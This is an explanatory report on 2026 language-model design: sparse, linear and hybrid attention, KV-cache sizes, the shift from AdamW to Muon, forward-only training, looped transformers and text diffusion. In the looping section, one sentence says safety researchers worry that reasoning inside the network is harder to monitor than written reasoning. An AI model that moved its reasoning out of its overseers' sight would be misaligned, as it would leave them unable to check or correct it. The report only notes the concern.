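1. The indexer compares the current token with every earlier token, using its own short queries and keys.
2. Each block receives the highest score of any token in it.
3. The indexer selects 16 blocks, always including the one that contains the current token.
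4. The main attention works as usual, but only on the selected blocks, which hold at most 2,048 tokens.

The indexer still compares all pairs of tokens, so computation still grows quadratically with input length, but there is much less of it. For *N* tokens, full attention in the test model takes 16,384 × *N*² operations per layer. The indexer takes 512 × *N*², and the main attention takes about 67 million × *N*. The total falls by a factor of 28.4 at a million tokens but only 6.4 at 32,768, and the factor can never exceed 32. The measured gains were smaller because selecting blocks takes time and makes memory access less regular. At a million tokens, the model processed its input 14.2 times faster and generated output 7.6 times faster.

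Like a mixture-of-experts router, the indexer is hard to train because selecting the top few items gives no useful gradient. Lai and colleagues therefore added a second loss that pushes the indexer's scores towards the main attention's weights for the same tokens.

Sparse attention reads less of the cache but still stores all of it, since any token may turn out to be useful later.

### Replacing the cache with a fixed-size memory

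Linear attention gives up the growing list. Each head keeps a matrix of fixed size, adds every new token to it and multiplies it by the query to get the output:

new matrix = old matrix + value × keyᵀ

The matrix in Kimi K3 has 128 by 128 numbers, according to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. At 2 bytes per number, it takes up 32 KiB per head, as much memory as the keys and values of 64 tokens. It stays the same size whether the input has a thousand tokens or a million.

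Simple addition mixes old and new content. Suppose the matrix returns 5 for some key, and the same key arrives again with the value 8. After the addition it would return 13. The delta rule, which SemiAnalysis explains in its account of Kimi K3, first checks what the matrix returns for the key and then corrects part of the error:

new matrix = old matrix − *β* × (old matrix × key − value) × keyᵀ

With a key of length 1 and *β* = 1, the matrix now returns 8. With *β* = 0.5 it returns 6.5.

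Gated DeltaNet, which Alibaba's Qwen models use, also shrinks the whole matrix a little at each step, so old content fades. Kimi Delta Attention uses a separate fading rate for each feature of the keys. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) explains that this lets it keep some kinds of information while clearing others. Lightning Attention, which MiniMax and Ant Group have used, is a simpler variant.

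Mamba-2 works very similarly, though it comes from a different field, the mathematics of systems that change over time. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows that an earlier token's influence in Mamba-2 is its match with the current token's query multiplied by every fading factor applied since. If every factor were 0.99, 37 percent of the influence would remain after 100 tokens and 0.004 percent after 1,000. The factors depend on the input, so a model can learn to keep important content for longer.

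With all these methods, the model loses the ability to look up an individual token. A 128 by 128 matrix can hold at most 128 keys that do not interfere with each other, and a long document contains far more tokens than that.

### Most new designs are hybrids

Developers usually combine the methods in a hybrid, with mostly efficient layers and a few attention layers that can still find exact details. Tan and colleagues at Alibaba classified 58 releases from 14 model families, and they also counted models that mix sliding windows and full attention as hybrids. None of the 6 releases from 2022 and 2023 was a hybrid, compared with 9 of 25 in 2024 and 2025 and 17 of 27 in 2026, up to 22 September.

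They also examined 11 of the highest-scoring open-weight models on that date, all of which kept some way to look up stored entries for earlier text. One of them, K2-Horizon, used full grouped-query attention throughout, so a developer could still reach the leading group without any of the more efficient methods.

Every model that the larger gallery lists for 2026 also has some attention layers, even Ant Group's Ling 2.5, which has 10 of them alongside 70 Lightning Attention layers. Some models use sparse attention instead of full attention, as Z.ai's GLM-5 does in all 78 of its layers. As with mixture of experts, neither list shows what the closed laboratories use in their flagship models.

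### MiniMax changes course twice

In January 2025 MiniMax released MiniMax-Text-01, which combined Lightning Attention with full attention. It released a reasoning model, M1, in June. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) presented Lightning Attention as a way to reduce the compute needed for long chains of thought, and reported that the model scored 86.0 percent on the 2024 AIME, second among open-weight models. Four months later, MiniMax released M2 with full attention in all 62 layers.

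Haohai Sun, who led M2's pretraining, gave the reasons in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*. The hybrid had matched full attention on the benchmarks of the time, but at a larger scale it was clearly worse at multi-hop reasoning, which means combining several facts from different places. The team built a test for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to catch up. But nobody knew whether the test would still predict real performance in an even larger model, or whether the hybrid had other hidden weaknesses.

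Detecting a reliable difference between two attention designs takes far more computation as tasks get harder. Some problems also appear only at scale. For example, MiniMax had serious trouble with numerical precision during M1's reinforcement learning.

Software was another obstacle. Linear attention in theory takes less compute than full attention after a few thousand tokens, but existing implementations spent much of their time waiting for memory access and needed higher numerical precision. They also lacked good support for two common time-saving techniques: prefix caching, which reuses stored results when a new request begins with the same text as an earlier one, and speculative decoding, in which a fast component drafts several tokens and the main model checks them together.

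Sun gave no test scores. *The MiniMax-M2 Series*, a technical report MiniMax published in May 2026, compares full attention with a sliding-window hybrid, not with Lightning Attention, and Raschka summarises the results. At 32,000 tokens, both versions scored 99 on two tasks from RULER, a set of tests for long inputs. At 128,000 tokens, full attention scored 90 on a task that asks for the most common words in a text, and the hybrid scored 72. Results on shorter tests were mixed, and the hybrid did better on two evaluations of agents. These figures support MiniMax's caution about long inputs, but Sun's account is still the only evidence for the multi-hop deficits in MiniMax's linear design.

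Others drew a stronger conclusion than MiniMax did. In *Trouble in LA LA Land*, tscholak (2025) wrote that within days people online were convinced that efficient attention was dead, and objected that MiniMax had not claimed this. VentureBeat later reported that such shortcuts had "crippled" the model's multi-hop reasoning. MiniMax (2025) republished Sun's explanation, including his statement that the company was still working on efficient attention.

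MiniMax M3 followed on 13 June 2026, with sparse attention in 57 of its 60 layers and a window of about a million tokens. In October a successor used sparse attention in all 60. Unlike the 2025 design, sparse attention keeps the ordinary keys and values, so it avoids the precision problems of a single matrix that the model updates at every step. Lai and colleagues chose it partly to reuse as much existing software and hardware as possible. M3 also needs only 120 KiB of cache per token. That figure matches a design with four key-value heads per layer instead of M2.5's eight, and is not a result of sparsity.

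MiniMax had to train a new model to correct its choice. M2 has 9.8 billion active parameters and was trained on 29.2 trillion tokens, which took about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, excluding the attention comparisons. MiniMax would presumably have trained a new model in 2025 anyway, so the main downsides of the reversal were that it lost the use of the software and expertise it had built up for Lightning Attention, and that M2 was more expensive to run on long inputs.

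### Other developers moved in different directions

In February 2026, less than four months after M2's release, Alibaba moved a hybrid design with linear attention into its flagship model, Qwen3.5, according to *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*. It had first released the design in a side branch, Qwen3-Next, while its main Qwen3 models kept full attention. Qwen3-Next had a native context window of 262,144 tokens, up from about 32,000 in the largest open Qwen3 model. Testing on a side branch would have limited the damage if the design had failed.

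This is evidence that MiniMax's difficulties did not apply to linear attention in general. MiniMax may have had them because Lightning Attention, unlike Gated DeltaNet, cannot correct stored content. But Ant Group also used Lightning Attention in the trillion-parameter Ling 2.5, released in the same month as Qwen3.5. Ling was not among the strongest models on benchmarks, but on inputs of 32,000 tokens it processed 3.5 times as much text per second as Kimi K2, a model of the same size.

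The table uses the gallery's figures for the part of the cache that grows with the input.

| Model | Release | Attention design | Cache per token (KiB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 61 latent | 68.6 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 69 Kimi Delta Attention, 24 latent | 27 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 69 Kimi Delta Attention, 24 sparse latent | 33 |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | 78 sparse latent | 107 |
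| GLM-5.3-Flash | August 2026 | 34 Kimi Delta Attention, 11 sparse latent | 11.7 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | February 2026 | 62 full | 248 |
| MiniMax M3 | June 2026 | 3 full, 57 sparse | 120 |
| Qwen3.5 | February 2026 | 45 Gated DeltaNet, 15 full | 30 |
| DeepSeek-V4 (flagship preview) | April 2026 | Compressed, partly sparse | 9.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | September 2026 | Compressed, with entries shared between layers | 3.1 |

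Methods spread quickly between developers. Z.ai adopted DeepSeek's sparse attention in GLM-5 about four and a half months after V3.2-Exp, close to the median lag for reasoning models. In June 2026, Z.ai reduced the indexer's computation by reusing each selection in the next three layers. Moonshot AI published Kimi Delta Attention before releasing K3, and three other developers, Upstage, Ant Group and Z.ai, released models that used it within five weeks in July and August.

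New attention designs also require new software for running the models. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) describes adapting one widely used program. K3 has two kinds of memory, an ordinary cache and a matrix that the model overwrites as it goes, and most of the program's assumptions failed in some case. In prefix caching, for example, the program can cut an ordinary cache at any token and reuse the beginning, but it can reuse an overwritten matrix only if it saved a copy at the right moment. LMSYS worked with Moonshot and Nvidia in advance and still supported K3 on the day of its release.

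### Changing attention in a trained model

Developers can sometimes change the attention method of a model they have already trained. Lai and colleagues tested this on a 109-billion-parameter model. They trained it with full attention on 2.6 trillion tokens, then used another 400 billion to convert it to sparse attention. For the first 40 billion of those, the model kept using full attention while the indexer learned to imitate it.

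The converted model scored 66.8 on MMLU, compared with 67.0 for a model that used full attention for the same 3 trillion tokens. It scored 73.7 instead of 76.2 on school maths problems and 57.9 instead of 61.0 on a programming test. A model that used sparse attention almost from the start beat the full-attention model on all three. Conversion therefore lowers quality a little, but it lets a laboratory reuse an existing model instead of training a new one.

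Moonshot changed the attention in a finished flagship model, Kimi K3, and released the result as K3.1 Pro 100 days after K3. During post-training, it switched the 24 latent-attention layers to sparse attention and left the other 69 layers unchanged. The cache grew from 27 to 33 KiB per token, which is what an extra indexer key of 128 numbers in each of the 24 layers would add. The change reduces computation on long inputs but doesn't save memory.

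MiniMax had less success when it tried to convert a model to sliding windows before M2. Sun reports that performance fell noticeably as inputs grew longer, whether the team mixed the two kinds of attention within layers or between them. The team found that certain heads learn early in pretraining to retrieve distant text, and that later training can hardly change them. Leaving those heads unconverted would require finding them all, which is nearly impossible. The later conversions probably worked because an indexer can still select distant tokens for such heads, whereas a sliding window excludes those tokens.

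Converting a model to linear attention is a bigger change because the model loses its stored keys and values. Tan and colleagues describe several methods that begin by training the new layers to reproduce the internal results of the old ones. Developers then choose which full-attention layers to keep. In one method, they restore full attention in one layer at a time, measure how much closer this brings the model's predictions to the original's, and keep full attention in the layers where it makes the most difference.

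### Positions and training for long inputs

Even with an attention design that requires less compute, a model needs information about each token's position to use a long input. Without that information, a given query and key produce the same score at any distance.

Most models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate each query and key by an angle proportional to the token's position. The attention score then depends on the difference between the two angles, which reflects the distance between the tokens. Models become unreliable on inputs longer than those they were trained on, because the angles fall outside the range covered in training. YaRN rescales the rotations so that longer distances fall within that range. It extends Qwen3.5's context window from 262,144 tokens to about a million.

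Other models omit position encodings from some layers. Kimi K3 has none in its latent-attention layers. Its linear-attention layers already give the model information about position, because they process tokens in order and let older content fade.

Training on long texts takes a lot of compute, so developers do most of it on shorter ones and increase the length in stages. According to *Kimi K3*, a set of research notes by an outside reader, Moonshot trained K3 in four stages, increasing the length from 8,000 tokens to a million. Lai and colleagues trained their converted model on about 140 billion tokens of long inputs, less than 5 percent of the 3 trillion tokens it had already processed. Baidu pretrained ERNIE 5.5 Flash on texts of up to 128,000 tokens and raised the limit to a million only in fine-tuning.

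### How much of a long window is usable?

Google announced a context window of a million tokens with Gemini 1.5 Pro in February 2024. This length became normal among open-weight models during 2026. Of the 11 models with more than 100 billion parameters that the gallery lists from January to March, one had a native window of a million tokens. Of the 19 it lists from September to late November, at least 16 did.

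A model that accepts long inputs does not necessarily use them well. Tan and colleagues note that a longer text contains more passages that resemble the right one, which makes retrieval harder.

Lai and colleagues' results at 128,000 tokens show how much this depends on the task. Their full-attention model scored 96.6 on RULER tasks that require retrieving facts planted in the text and 97.8 on following a chain of linked variables, but only 46.4 on finding the most frequent words and 47.8 on answering questions. The converted sparse model scored within 2.3 points of it on each task. The model was fairly small and lacked the usual post-training, and M2 scored much higher on finding frequent words, at 90. Still, a model can find nearly every planted fact in a long text and correctly answer fewer than half of the questions about it, so retrieval tests alone overstate how much of the window is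 useful.

Evidence at full length is scarcer. Lai and colleagues measured speed at a million tokens, but their main quality tests stop at 128,000, an eighth of M3's window. Domyn trained its small model Domyn Edge, released in October 2026, on sequences of up to 1,048,576 tokens but recommends using no more than 262,144.

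## Training by gradient descent: new optimisers, the same principle

Developers trained all the reasoning models, mixtures of experts and new attention designs described so far by gradient descent, using backpropagation to calculate the gradients. They did change the optimiser, the rule that uses the gradients to update the model's weights. Between 2024 and 2026, several leading open-weight developers moved from AdamW, the standard for about a decade, to the newer Muon.

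### One step on one weight

Take a network with a single weight of 3. It multiplies an input of 2 and outputs 6, but the correct answer is 10. If the loss is the squared error, it is (6 − 10)² = 16. The gradient is the slope of the loss as the weight changes:

gradient = 2 × (output − target) × input = 2 × (6 − 10) × 2 = −16

The minus sign means that a larger weight would lower the loss. With a step size of 0.01, the new weight is 3 − 0.01 × (−16) = 3.16. The output rises to 6.32 and the loss falls to about 13.5.

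Backpropagation extends this to earlier layers. Suppose the input of 2 was produced by multiplying an earlier input of 1 by an earlier weight of 2. The computer already has the slope of the loss with respect to the output, 2 × (6 − 10) = −8. It multiplies this by the later weight, 3, and by the earlier input, 1, to get the earlier weight's gradient, −24. It finds the gradient for every weight in one pass by working backwards through the network.

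A backward pass computes the gradient for every weight and takes only about as much computation as two forward passes, so training takes about three times as much computation per token as running the model. Estimating the gradient by nudging each weight separately and running the network again would take 100 billion runs for a model with 100 billion weights.

Backpropagation requires memory to store the intermediate results of the forward pass. It also requires operations with a useful gradient, which selecting experts or tokens lacks.

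Reinforcement learning for reasoning also updates the weights by gradients. The program that marks an answer right or wrong is not differentiable, but GRPO needs only the gradient of the model's own token probabilities, which it multiplies by each attempt's advantage. Researchers can therefore swap optimisers in this stage too. *When Does Muon Help Agentic Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), for example, tested Muon for training agents.

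### How Muon changes the step

*Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (Apte, 2026) identifies the plain method, which uses gradients from small random batches of data, with a scheme that Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro studied in 1951. Adam, from 2014, uses momentum, which averages recent gradients to reduce noise, and divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. AdamW adds weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step.

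Adam treats every weight as a separate number, but most of a transformer's weights belong to matrices. Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in December 2024, uses that structure. Any matrix is a combination of independent directions, each with a strength called a singular value. In a typical update, a few directions are much stronger than the rest. Muon keeps the directions but makes their strengths nearly equal, so that training does not concentrate on a few of them. The resulting update is close to an orthogonal matrix, whose strengths all equal 1.

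Muon takes three steps for each weight matrix:

1. It adds the new gradient to a running total of earlier gradients, which fades by 5 percent per step.
2. It scales this total down and applies a formula called a Newton–Schulz iteration five times, which changes every strength *x* to 3.4445*x* − 4.7750*x*³ + 2.0315*x*⁵.
3. It multiplies the result by the step size and subtracts it from the weights.

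Suppose the running total has two directions with strengths 10 and 1. Scaling turns these into 0.995 and 0.0995. After one iteration they are about 0.70 and 0.34, and after five they are about 0.70 and 0.71. The software can apply the formula to the whole matrix without separating the directions, using only matrix multiplications, which accelerators do quickly.

Muon stores one running number per weight, whereas Adam stores two. But Muon works only on matrices, so developers usually keep AdamW for the model's other weights, and also for the tables that convert tokens to numbers and back.

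Muon also lacks a guarantee that plain gradient descent has. *On MUON optimization* (Do, Dereich and Jentzen, 2026) proves that on a simple problem with skewed data, Muon fails to settle at the best answer for almost every batch size, however long it runs. A simplified example shows why. Suppose that at the best answer, nine examples in ten have a gradient of −1 and one has a gradient of +9. The average is zero, so plain gradient descent stays there on average. A method that takes equal steps whatever the gradient's size would step mostly in one direction and drift away. Larger batches reduce the error because they average the gradients first. Laboratories were already using Muon to train large models when this proof appeared.

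### How much computation it saves

Moonshot AI made the best-known efficiency claim in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2025). Its researchers found that the original Muon lost its advantage in larger models because some weights kept growing. They added weight decay and adjusted the size of each update to the shape of the matrix. On five dense models with 399 million to 1.5 billion parameters, the revised Muon needed about 52 percent as much training computation as AdamW to reach the same loss.

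Moonshot also trained two copies of a 16-billion-parameter mixture of experts that differed only in the optimiser. After 1.2 trillion tokens, the Muon version scored 37.2 percent on a programming test and 19.8 percent on competition maths, compared with 29.3 and 16.1 percent for the AdamW version. The two were almost equal on MMLU, and the Muon version did worse on a set of difficult reasoning tasks, scoring 43.2 percent against 45.3. In Moonshot's fitted curves, AdamW's loss falls slightly faster as computation grows. If that trend held, Muon's advantage would shrink in larger runs, but the difference is too small to support a firm prediction.

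Other groups' estimates of the saving differ. *Muon* (2025) reports that the optimiser needed 48 to 52 percent of AdamW's computation, in line with Moonshot's result. But *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025), by the company Essential AI, found that it needed only 10 to 15 percent fewer tokens to reach the same loss. The computation and token figures are not directly comparable, because Moonshot varied model size and training data together. Essential AI also found that the advantage held or grew with larger batches, which suit laboratories with many chips.

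*When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compared the optimisers by training time instead. AdamW did better on two small language models, and Muon did better on two image models. Muon's own calculations took more than half of the training time. Muon was also more sensitive to its settings. With settings drawn at random from the tested range, it lost 13.7 percent on the paper's measure of performance, compared with 7.5 percent for AdamW.

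The time penalty should be much smaller in a large run, because Muon's extra work depends on the size of the matrices, not on the number of tokens in the batch. When NVIDIA tested the architecture of Moonshot's Kimi K2 on 256 chips, the speed of the model's own calculations fell about 2 percent with Muon, from 1,051 to 1,029 trillion operations per second per chip. *Dion* (2025) puts the theoretical overhead for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B at 0.5 percent, but this assumes that chips never repeat each other's work, and in the software of the time they did.

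Even a 10 percent saving would be valuable in a training run that costs millions of dollars. The claim that Muon halves the compute needed for training is based mainly on tests of models far smaller than the ones laboratories sell.

### Who switched, and what it cost them

Moonshot used Muon for Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model, in July 2025. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that the laboratory trained the model on 15.5 trillion tokens without any sudden jumps in the loss. Moonshot first had to deal with attention scores that grew out of control. After every step, its software checks the largest score and shrinks the query and key weights if that score exceeds a limit. If the limit were 100 and the largest score 200, the two changes together would halve the scores.

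Z.ai had also adopted Muon for GLM-4.5, whose report came out less than six months after Moonshot's Muon paper, close to the median lag for reasoning models. Z.ai used Muon again for GLM-5, according to the PyTorch machine learning project. DeepSeek switched to Muon with V4, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives faster convergence and better stability as the reasons. The training recipes have become very similar. In Apte's comparison, GLM-4.5, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4 all use a weight decay of 0.1 and reduce the step size to a tenth of its peak by the end of training.

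Developers have kept adjusting Muon since then. *Kimi K3* uses a version that treats each attention head separately, according to its research notes. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) does the same for queries and keys, and also replaces Adam for the token tables, leaving AdamW with only a small fraction of the weights. Apte found that reducing weight decay along with the step size, which takes a few lines of code, let a 932-million-parameter model reach the same loss in 264,000 steps instead of 374,000.

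Do and colleagues, citing an earlier survey, write that the highest-scoring models with a disclosed optimiser all use AdamW, Muon or a variant of Muon, and that only a minority now use AdamW. Closed laboratories generally do not disclose their optimisers. The *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists a 30-billion-parameter research model from November 2026 that still used a form of Adam, AdamH, which limits the size of the weights.

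Switching from AdamW to Muon required new training software, since Muon has to gather a whole matrix before calculating an update, while AdamW can process each piece separately. But Liu and colleagues reused the step sizes and weight decay they had tuned for AdamW, and developers kept their chips and architectures.

A pretrained model may be harder to switch to another optimiser. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B with Muon, it scored 85.8 percent on school maths problems, compared with 89.8 with Adam. They suspected that the cause was a mismatch with the pretraining optimiser. Their own models scored 68.0 percent on the same test when both stages used Muon, and 62.1 when pretraining used AdamW and fine-tuning used Muon. But *Muon^p* (2026) found that Muon did worse than Adam in fine-tuning even on a model pretrained with Muon, so a mismatch cannot be the whole explanation.

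### Training without a backward pass

Muon reshapes the gradient but still depends on backpropagation to calculate it. Evolution strategies do without the backward pass. They try small random changes to the weights and keep moving towards the changes that scored well:

new weights = old weights + step size × average of (score × random change)

In the earlier example with a single weight of 3, raising the weight by 0.1 gives a loss of 14.44 and lowering it by 0.1 gives 17.64. Subtracting the second loss from the first and dividing by 0.2 gives −16, the same gradient that backpropagation gave. In a real network, each trial changes all the weights at once and returns only one number, so finding a good direction takes many trials.

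The method doesn't need to store intermediate results, works even when an operation has no slope, and requires chips working on different trials to exchange little besides their scores. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025), Xin Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned language models with up to 8 billion parameters this way and reported better results than with PPO and GRPO on an arithmetic puzzle.

Giving each trial its own random change to every weight is slow, though. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) presented EGGROLL, which builds each change by multiplying a tall, thin matrix by a short, wide one. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, the simplest version needs 8,192 random numbers per trial instead of 16.8 million. Each change is very restricted, but the sum of the changes from more than 4,096 trials can move the weights in any direction. The paper reported results competitive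 with GRPO on reasoning tasks. It also described pretraining a small language model using only whole-number arithmetic, which is awkward to do with backpropagation.

*EGGROLL, Unrolled* (Kaya and Hashemi, 2026) tested the approach on models with up to 14 billion parameters. Its method tries each change in one direction instead of both and compares the score with the average of the others, much as GRPO compares attempts within a group. Given the same amount of time, this version beat EGGROLL in 11 of 14 post-training settings and was never significantly worse. The paper does not compare it with backpropagation. It also proves that EGGROLL's average update is a modified gradient of a smoothed version of the objective, so evolution strategies challenge backpropagation more than gradient descent.

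Other forward-only methods are similar. MeZO, which Princeton researchers published in 2023, estimates the slope along one random direction from two forward passes. They used it to fine-tune models with up to 66 billion parameters, and on many tasks it nearly matched the performance of ordinary fine-tuning while using far less memory. The models were already pretrained, so they had much less to learn than a new model does.

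Local learning rules let each layer adjust its weights without an error signal from the layers above. In Geoffrey Hinton's forward-forward algorithm of 2022, each layer learns to respond strongly to real examples and weakly to false ones. Hinton tested it on small image-recognition networks, where it did somewhat worse than backpropagation on colour photographs. Each layer still follows a gradient of its own objective.

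### Better, or better supported?

Backpropagation may have persisted because nothing works as well, or because the alternatives have never had comparable tools and investment. The technical case for it is strongest in pretraining, where every token provides a precise error. A backward pass uses those errors to compute a gradient for each weight, while an evolution strategy reduces them to one score per trial. Backpropagation has less of an advantage in reinforcement learning, where an attempt of several thousand tokens often receives only a single reward. This probably explains why evolution strategies have done best in post-training.

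On the other hand, researchers have spent decades choosing architectures, number formats and step sizes that work with backpropagation, and standard libraries calculate gradients automatically. A rival method starts without this support, like the better technology that nobody adopts first in Arthur's model. Kaya and Hashemi's gains from a fairly simple change suggest that evolution strategies still have easy improvements left.

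Chips are probably not the main obstacle, since forward-only methods run on the same accelerators and can use laboratories' existing fast inference software. The move to Muon shows that developers will replace a ten-year-old default when experiments on small models suggest that doing so will save compute. It is weaker evidence that they would replace backpropagation, because that would mean reworking much more and perhaps accepting worse models for several years. The technical explanation seems more likely for pretraining, but the question is more open for post-training.

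A fair test would be to pretrain models of several sizes from scratch with each method, using the same data and total computation and similar tuning effort. If the extra computation that evolution strategies need kept growing with model size, that would point to a technical limit. If it stayed constant, or fell quickly as more people worked on the method, underinvestment would be the better explanation. For post-training, researchers would need to compare evolution strategies with well-tuned GRPO on models much larger than 14 billion parameters, and count the computation used in every trial.

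## Alternatives to the standard transformer: what has and has not reached the frontier

Evolution strategies could train an ordinary transformer without backpropagation. Other proposals keep backpropagation but change the transformer or what the network learns to predict. Looped models change the transformer least, running some of its layers more than once. Text diffusion models usually keep the layers but generate many tokens at a time. A few designs contain no transformer, and some researchers doubt that networks should learn mainly by predicting text.

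By late November 2026, looping had reached one developer's flagship model. Text diffusion was commercially available in fast, fairly small models, and the more radical designs were still research projects.

### Running the same layers again

A standard transformer passes each token through every layer once, whereas a looped transformer repeats some or all of its layers with the same weights. Raschka explains the method using Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs its 22 layers in order, then repeats the sequence. This gives the model the depth of a 44-layer network while storing only 22 layers.

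Reusing the same layers for a second pass saves memory for weights but very little computation. Each token still goes through 44 layers of computation, and in training the gradients flow back through both passes. The KV cache does not shrink either, because a token's representation changes between passes and the software must store the keys and values from both. Nanbeige's developers tried sharing one set between the passes, which halved the cache but made the model worse.

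The *LLM Architecture Gallery* describes four looped models released in 2026:

| Model | Release | Total parameters | Distinct layers | Layers run per token | Cache per token (KiB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 21 July | 4 billion | 22 | 44 | 176 |
| NVIDIA's looped model | 16 October | 4 billion | 36 | 56 | 224 |
| Inkling 2 Mini | 20 November | 26.4 billion | 24 | 48 | 192 |
| GLM-5.4 | 23 November | About 750 billion | 78 | 106 | 93 |

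Only Nanbeige repeats the whole stack. NVIDIA runs 8 layers once, repeats the next 20, and then runs another 8 once. Inkling 2 Mini, from the American start-up Thinking Machines Lab, runs its middle 12 layers three times, and Z.ai's GLM-5.4 runs layers 27 to 54 twice.

The three smaller models all store 4 KiB per token for each layer they run, so looping doubles Inkling's cache. Z.ai's GLM-5.4 avoids this doubling. According to the *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a repeated layer in GLM-5.4 reads the keys and values it selected on the first pass, plus a window of 128 tokens from the second. The part of the cache that grows with the input is about 93 KiB per token, the same as in the non-looped model Z.ai released in June.

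### What the loops add

Inkling 2 Mini uses 3.4 billion different parameters for each token, but some of them run three times, so it does as much computation as if it used 5.4 billion, or about 59 percent more. The developers also kept only the 128 most used of 384 experts per layer, as IT之家's *TML 发布循环 Transformer 模型 Inkling 2 Mini，多项表现在 100B 以内领先* reports. The resulting model takes up about 20 gigabytes and runs on a laptop. Reusing weights suits laptops well because memory usually limits them more than computation does.

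*20 ГБ и ноутбук* (2026) describes an experiment with a research version of the model whose number of passes could vary. Going from one pass to three raised its time horizon for problems solved without written reasoning from 16 to 37 seconds. A time horizon usually measures difficulty by how long a person would need. On a test of chained logical operations, the model kept improving up to 10 passes, although it had trained with at most 5. Thinking Machines made these measurements itself, as well as those behind its claim to lead other open models below 100 billion parameters on several programming tests.

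Z.ai says that GLM-5.4, which uses an architecture it calls Loop Transformer, is as capable as models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters (Mynavi News, *「GLM-5.4」発表。新アーキテクチャ「Loop Transformer」で推論能力を強化、ウェイトも安全性対策後公開か*, 2026). Nobody could check this at its release, because Z.ai had published neither full benchmark tables nor the weights, and there were no independent results yet (*Z.ai представила ИИ-модель GLM-5.4*, 2026). The company did describe a controlled comparison on a model with 30 billion parameters, in which looping brought a noticeable gain for about 10 percent more total training computation. Mathematics, scientific reasoning and long inputs improved most.

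According to Inc. Russia, GLM-5.4 also wrote 10 to 14 percent fewer reasoning tokens on some benchmarks, because some of the work moved from the written chain of thought into the loops. Each answer still takes more computation. If all layers take the same amount, running 106 instead of 78 requires 36 percent more computation per token, so an answer with 10 to 14 percent fewer tokens needs about 17 to 22 percent more. The extra computation is worthwhile only if the answers are better, and Z.ai admits that the model sometimes keeps checking its work for too long.

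Nanbeige and Z.ai compared training a looped model from scratch with different alternatives, so their findings can both be right even though they seem to disagree about how to make one. Nanbeige's developers found that training from scratch worked better than converting a finished transformer. Z.ai found that looped models trained from scratch did worse than ordinary transformers with the same training computation, so it converted GLM-5 instead. Z.ai also had a strong reason to reuse GLM-5, because it already owned the trained model, which has 750 billion parameters.

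### Eight years from idea to flagship

The idea dates from the Universal Transformer of 2018, which applied a single layer repeatedly and could give each token a different number of rounds. After each round, a small trained function produced a halting probability for each token, and the token stopped once the sum of its probabilities passed a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9 and probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, a token would stop after the third round.

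ByteDance's Ouro runs 48 layers four times, or 192 layer runs per token. It also has a learned exit, but Raschka noticed that the released software calculates all four passes before choosing an output, so exiting early on easy tokens saves no computation. Mixture-of-Recursions, from 2025, uses a router like the one in a mixture of experts to decide how many passes each token gets. An ordinary transformer did better at the smallest size tested, 135 million parameters, but at larger sizes the looped design caught up and was often ahead, particularly with small training budgets.

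There is one theoretical reason to expect a benefit. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows that transformers whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length can determine whether two points in a network of links are connected. Under standard assumptions, a transformer of fixed depth cannot do this for inputs of every length. Intuitively, each round can join two known routes into one twice as long, so 10 rounds cover routes of 1,024 links and 20 rounds cover about a million. The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them.

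Adoption was quick after Nanbeige's release. NVIDIA's model came 87 days later and GLM-5.4 after 125 days, and both lags were shorter than the median for reasoning models. Z.ai plans a much larger looped model next and is studying how to give hard problems more passes than easy ones.

OpenAI may have been ahead of Z.ai. Two days before GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, The Information reported that it used recurrent depth, another name for looping. TechRadar's *GPT-6 Astra lays the foundations for a new way of reasoning* presents this as fact, but OpenAI had not confirmed it when Raschka wrote about the model later that month. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said only that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. That would fit a model that loops once, but also an ordinary one with more layers. According to Fortune (2026), he promised to share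 more details of the architecture later. The report alarmed some safety researchers, who worry that reasoning inside the network is harder to monitor than written reasoning.

Raschka thinks it highly likely that Astra uses some form of looping, but he attributes most of Astra's quality to better data and training methods. In an earlier note, he called looping a "tiny architectural tweak". That is about right in terms of what a developer has to replace, because the attention, experts, optimiser and chips all stay the same. GLM-5.4 even kept most of what GLM-5 had learned.

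### Writing many tokens at once

Nearly all chatbots write from left to right, one token at a time. A text diffusion model begins with a row of blanks and fills them in over several rounds. In the version that LLaDA made well known, training hides a random fraction *t* of the tokens in a text, and the network predicts the hidden ones from everything it can see on both sides:

loss = −(1 ÷ *t*) × sum over hidden tokens of log(probability of the correct token)

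To write an answer, the model predicts a token for every blank, keeps the predictions it is most confident about, blanks out the rest and repeats. If it keeps 20 tokens per round, a 1,000-token answer takes 50 runs of the network, instead of the 1,000 needed to generate one token at a time.

This saves time but doesn't reduce the amount of arithmetic. In the simplest version, every round processes all 1,000 positions, for a total of 50,000 token calculations, while an ordinary model with a KV cache needs 1,000. The diffusion model can still finish first because a chip that writes one token at a time for one user spends most of its time waiting for data from memory. The advantage shrinks when a server handles many users at once, because the chip has less idle time. Newer versions therefore write in blocks so they can cache finished blocks.

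Filling several blanks at once also causes errors. Suppose the next two words could equally well be "New York" or "Los Angeles". A model that chooses each word separately will produce "New Angeles" or "Los York" half of the time. Using more rounds reduces these errors but makes generation slower.

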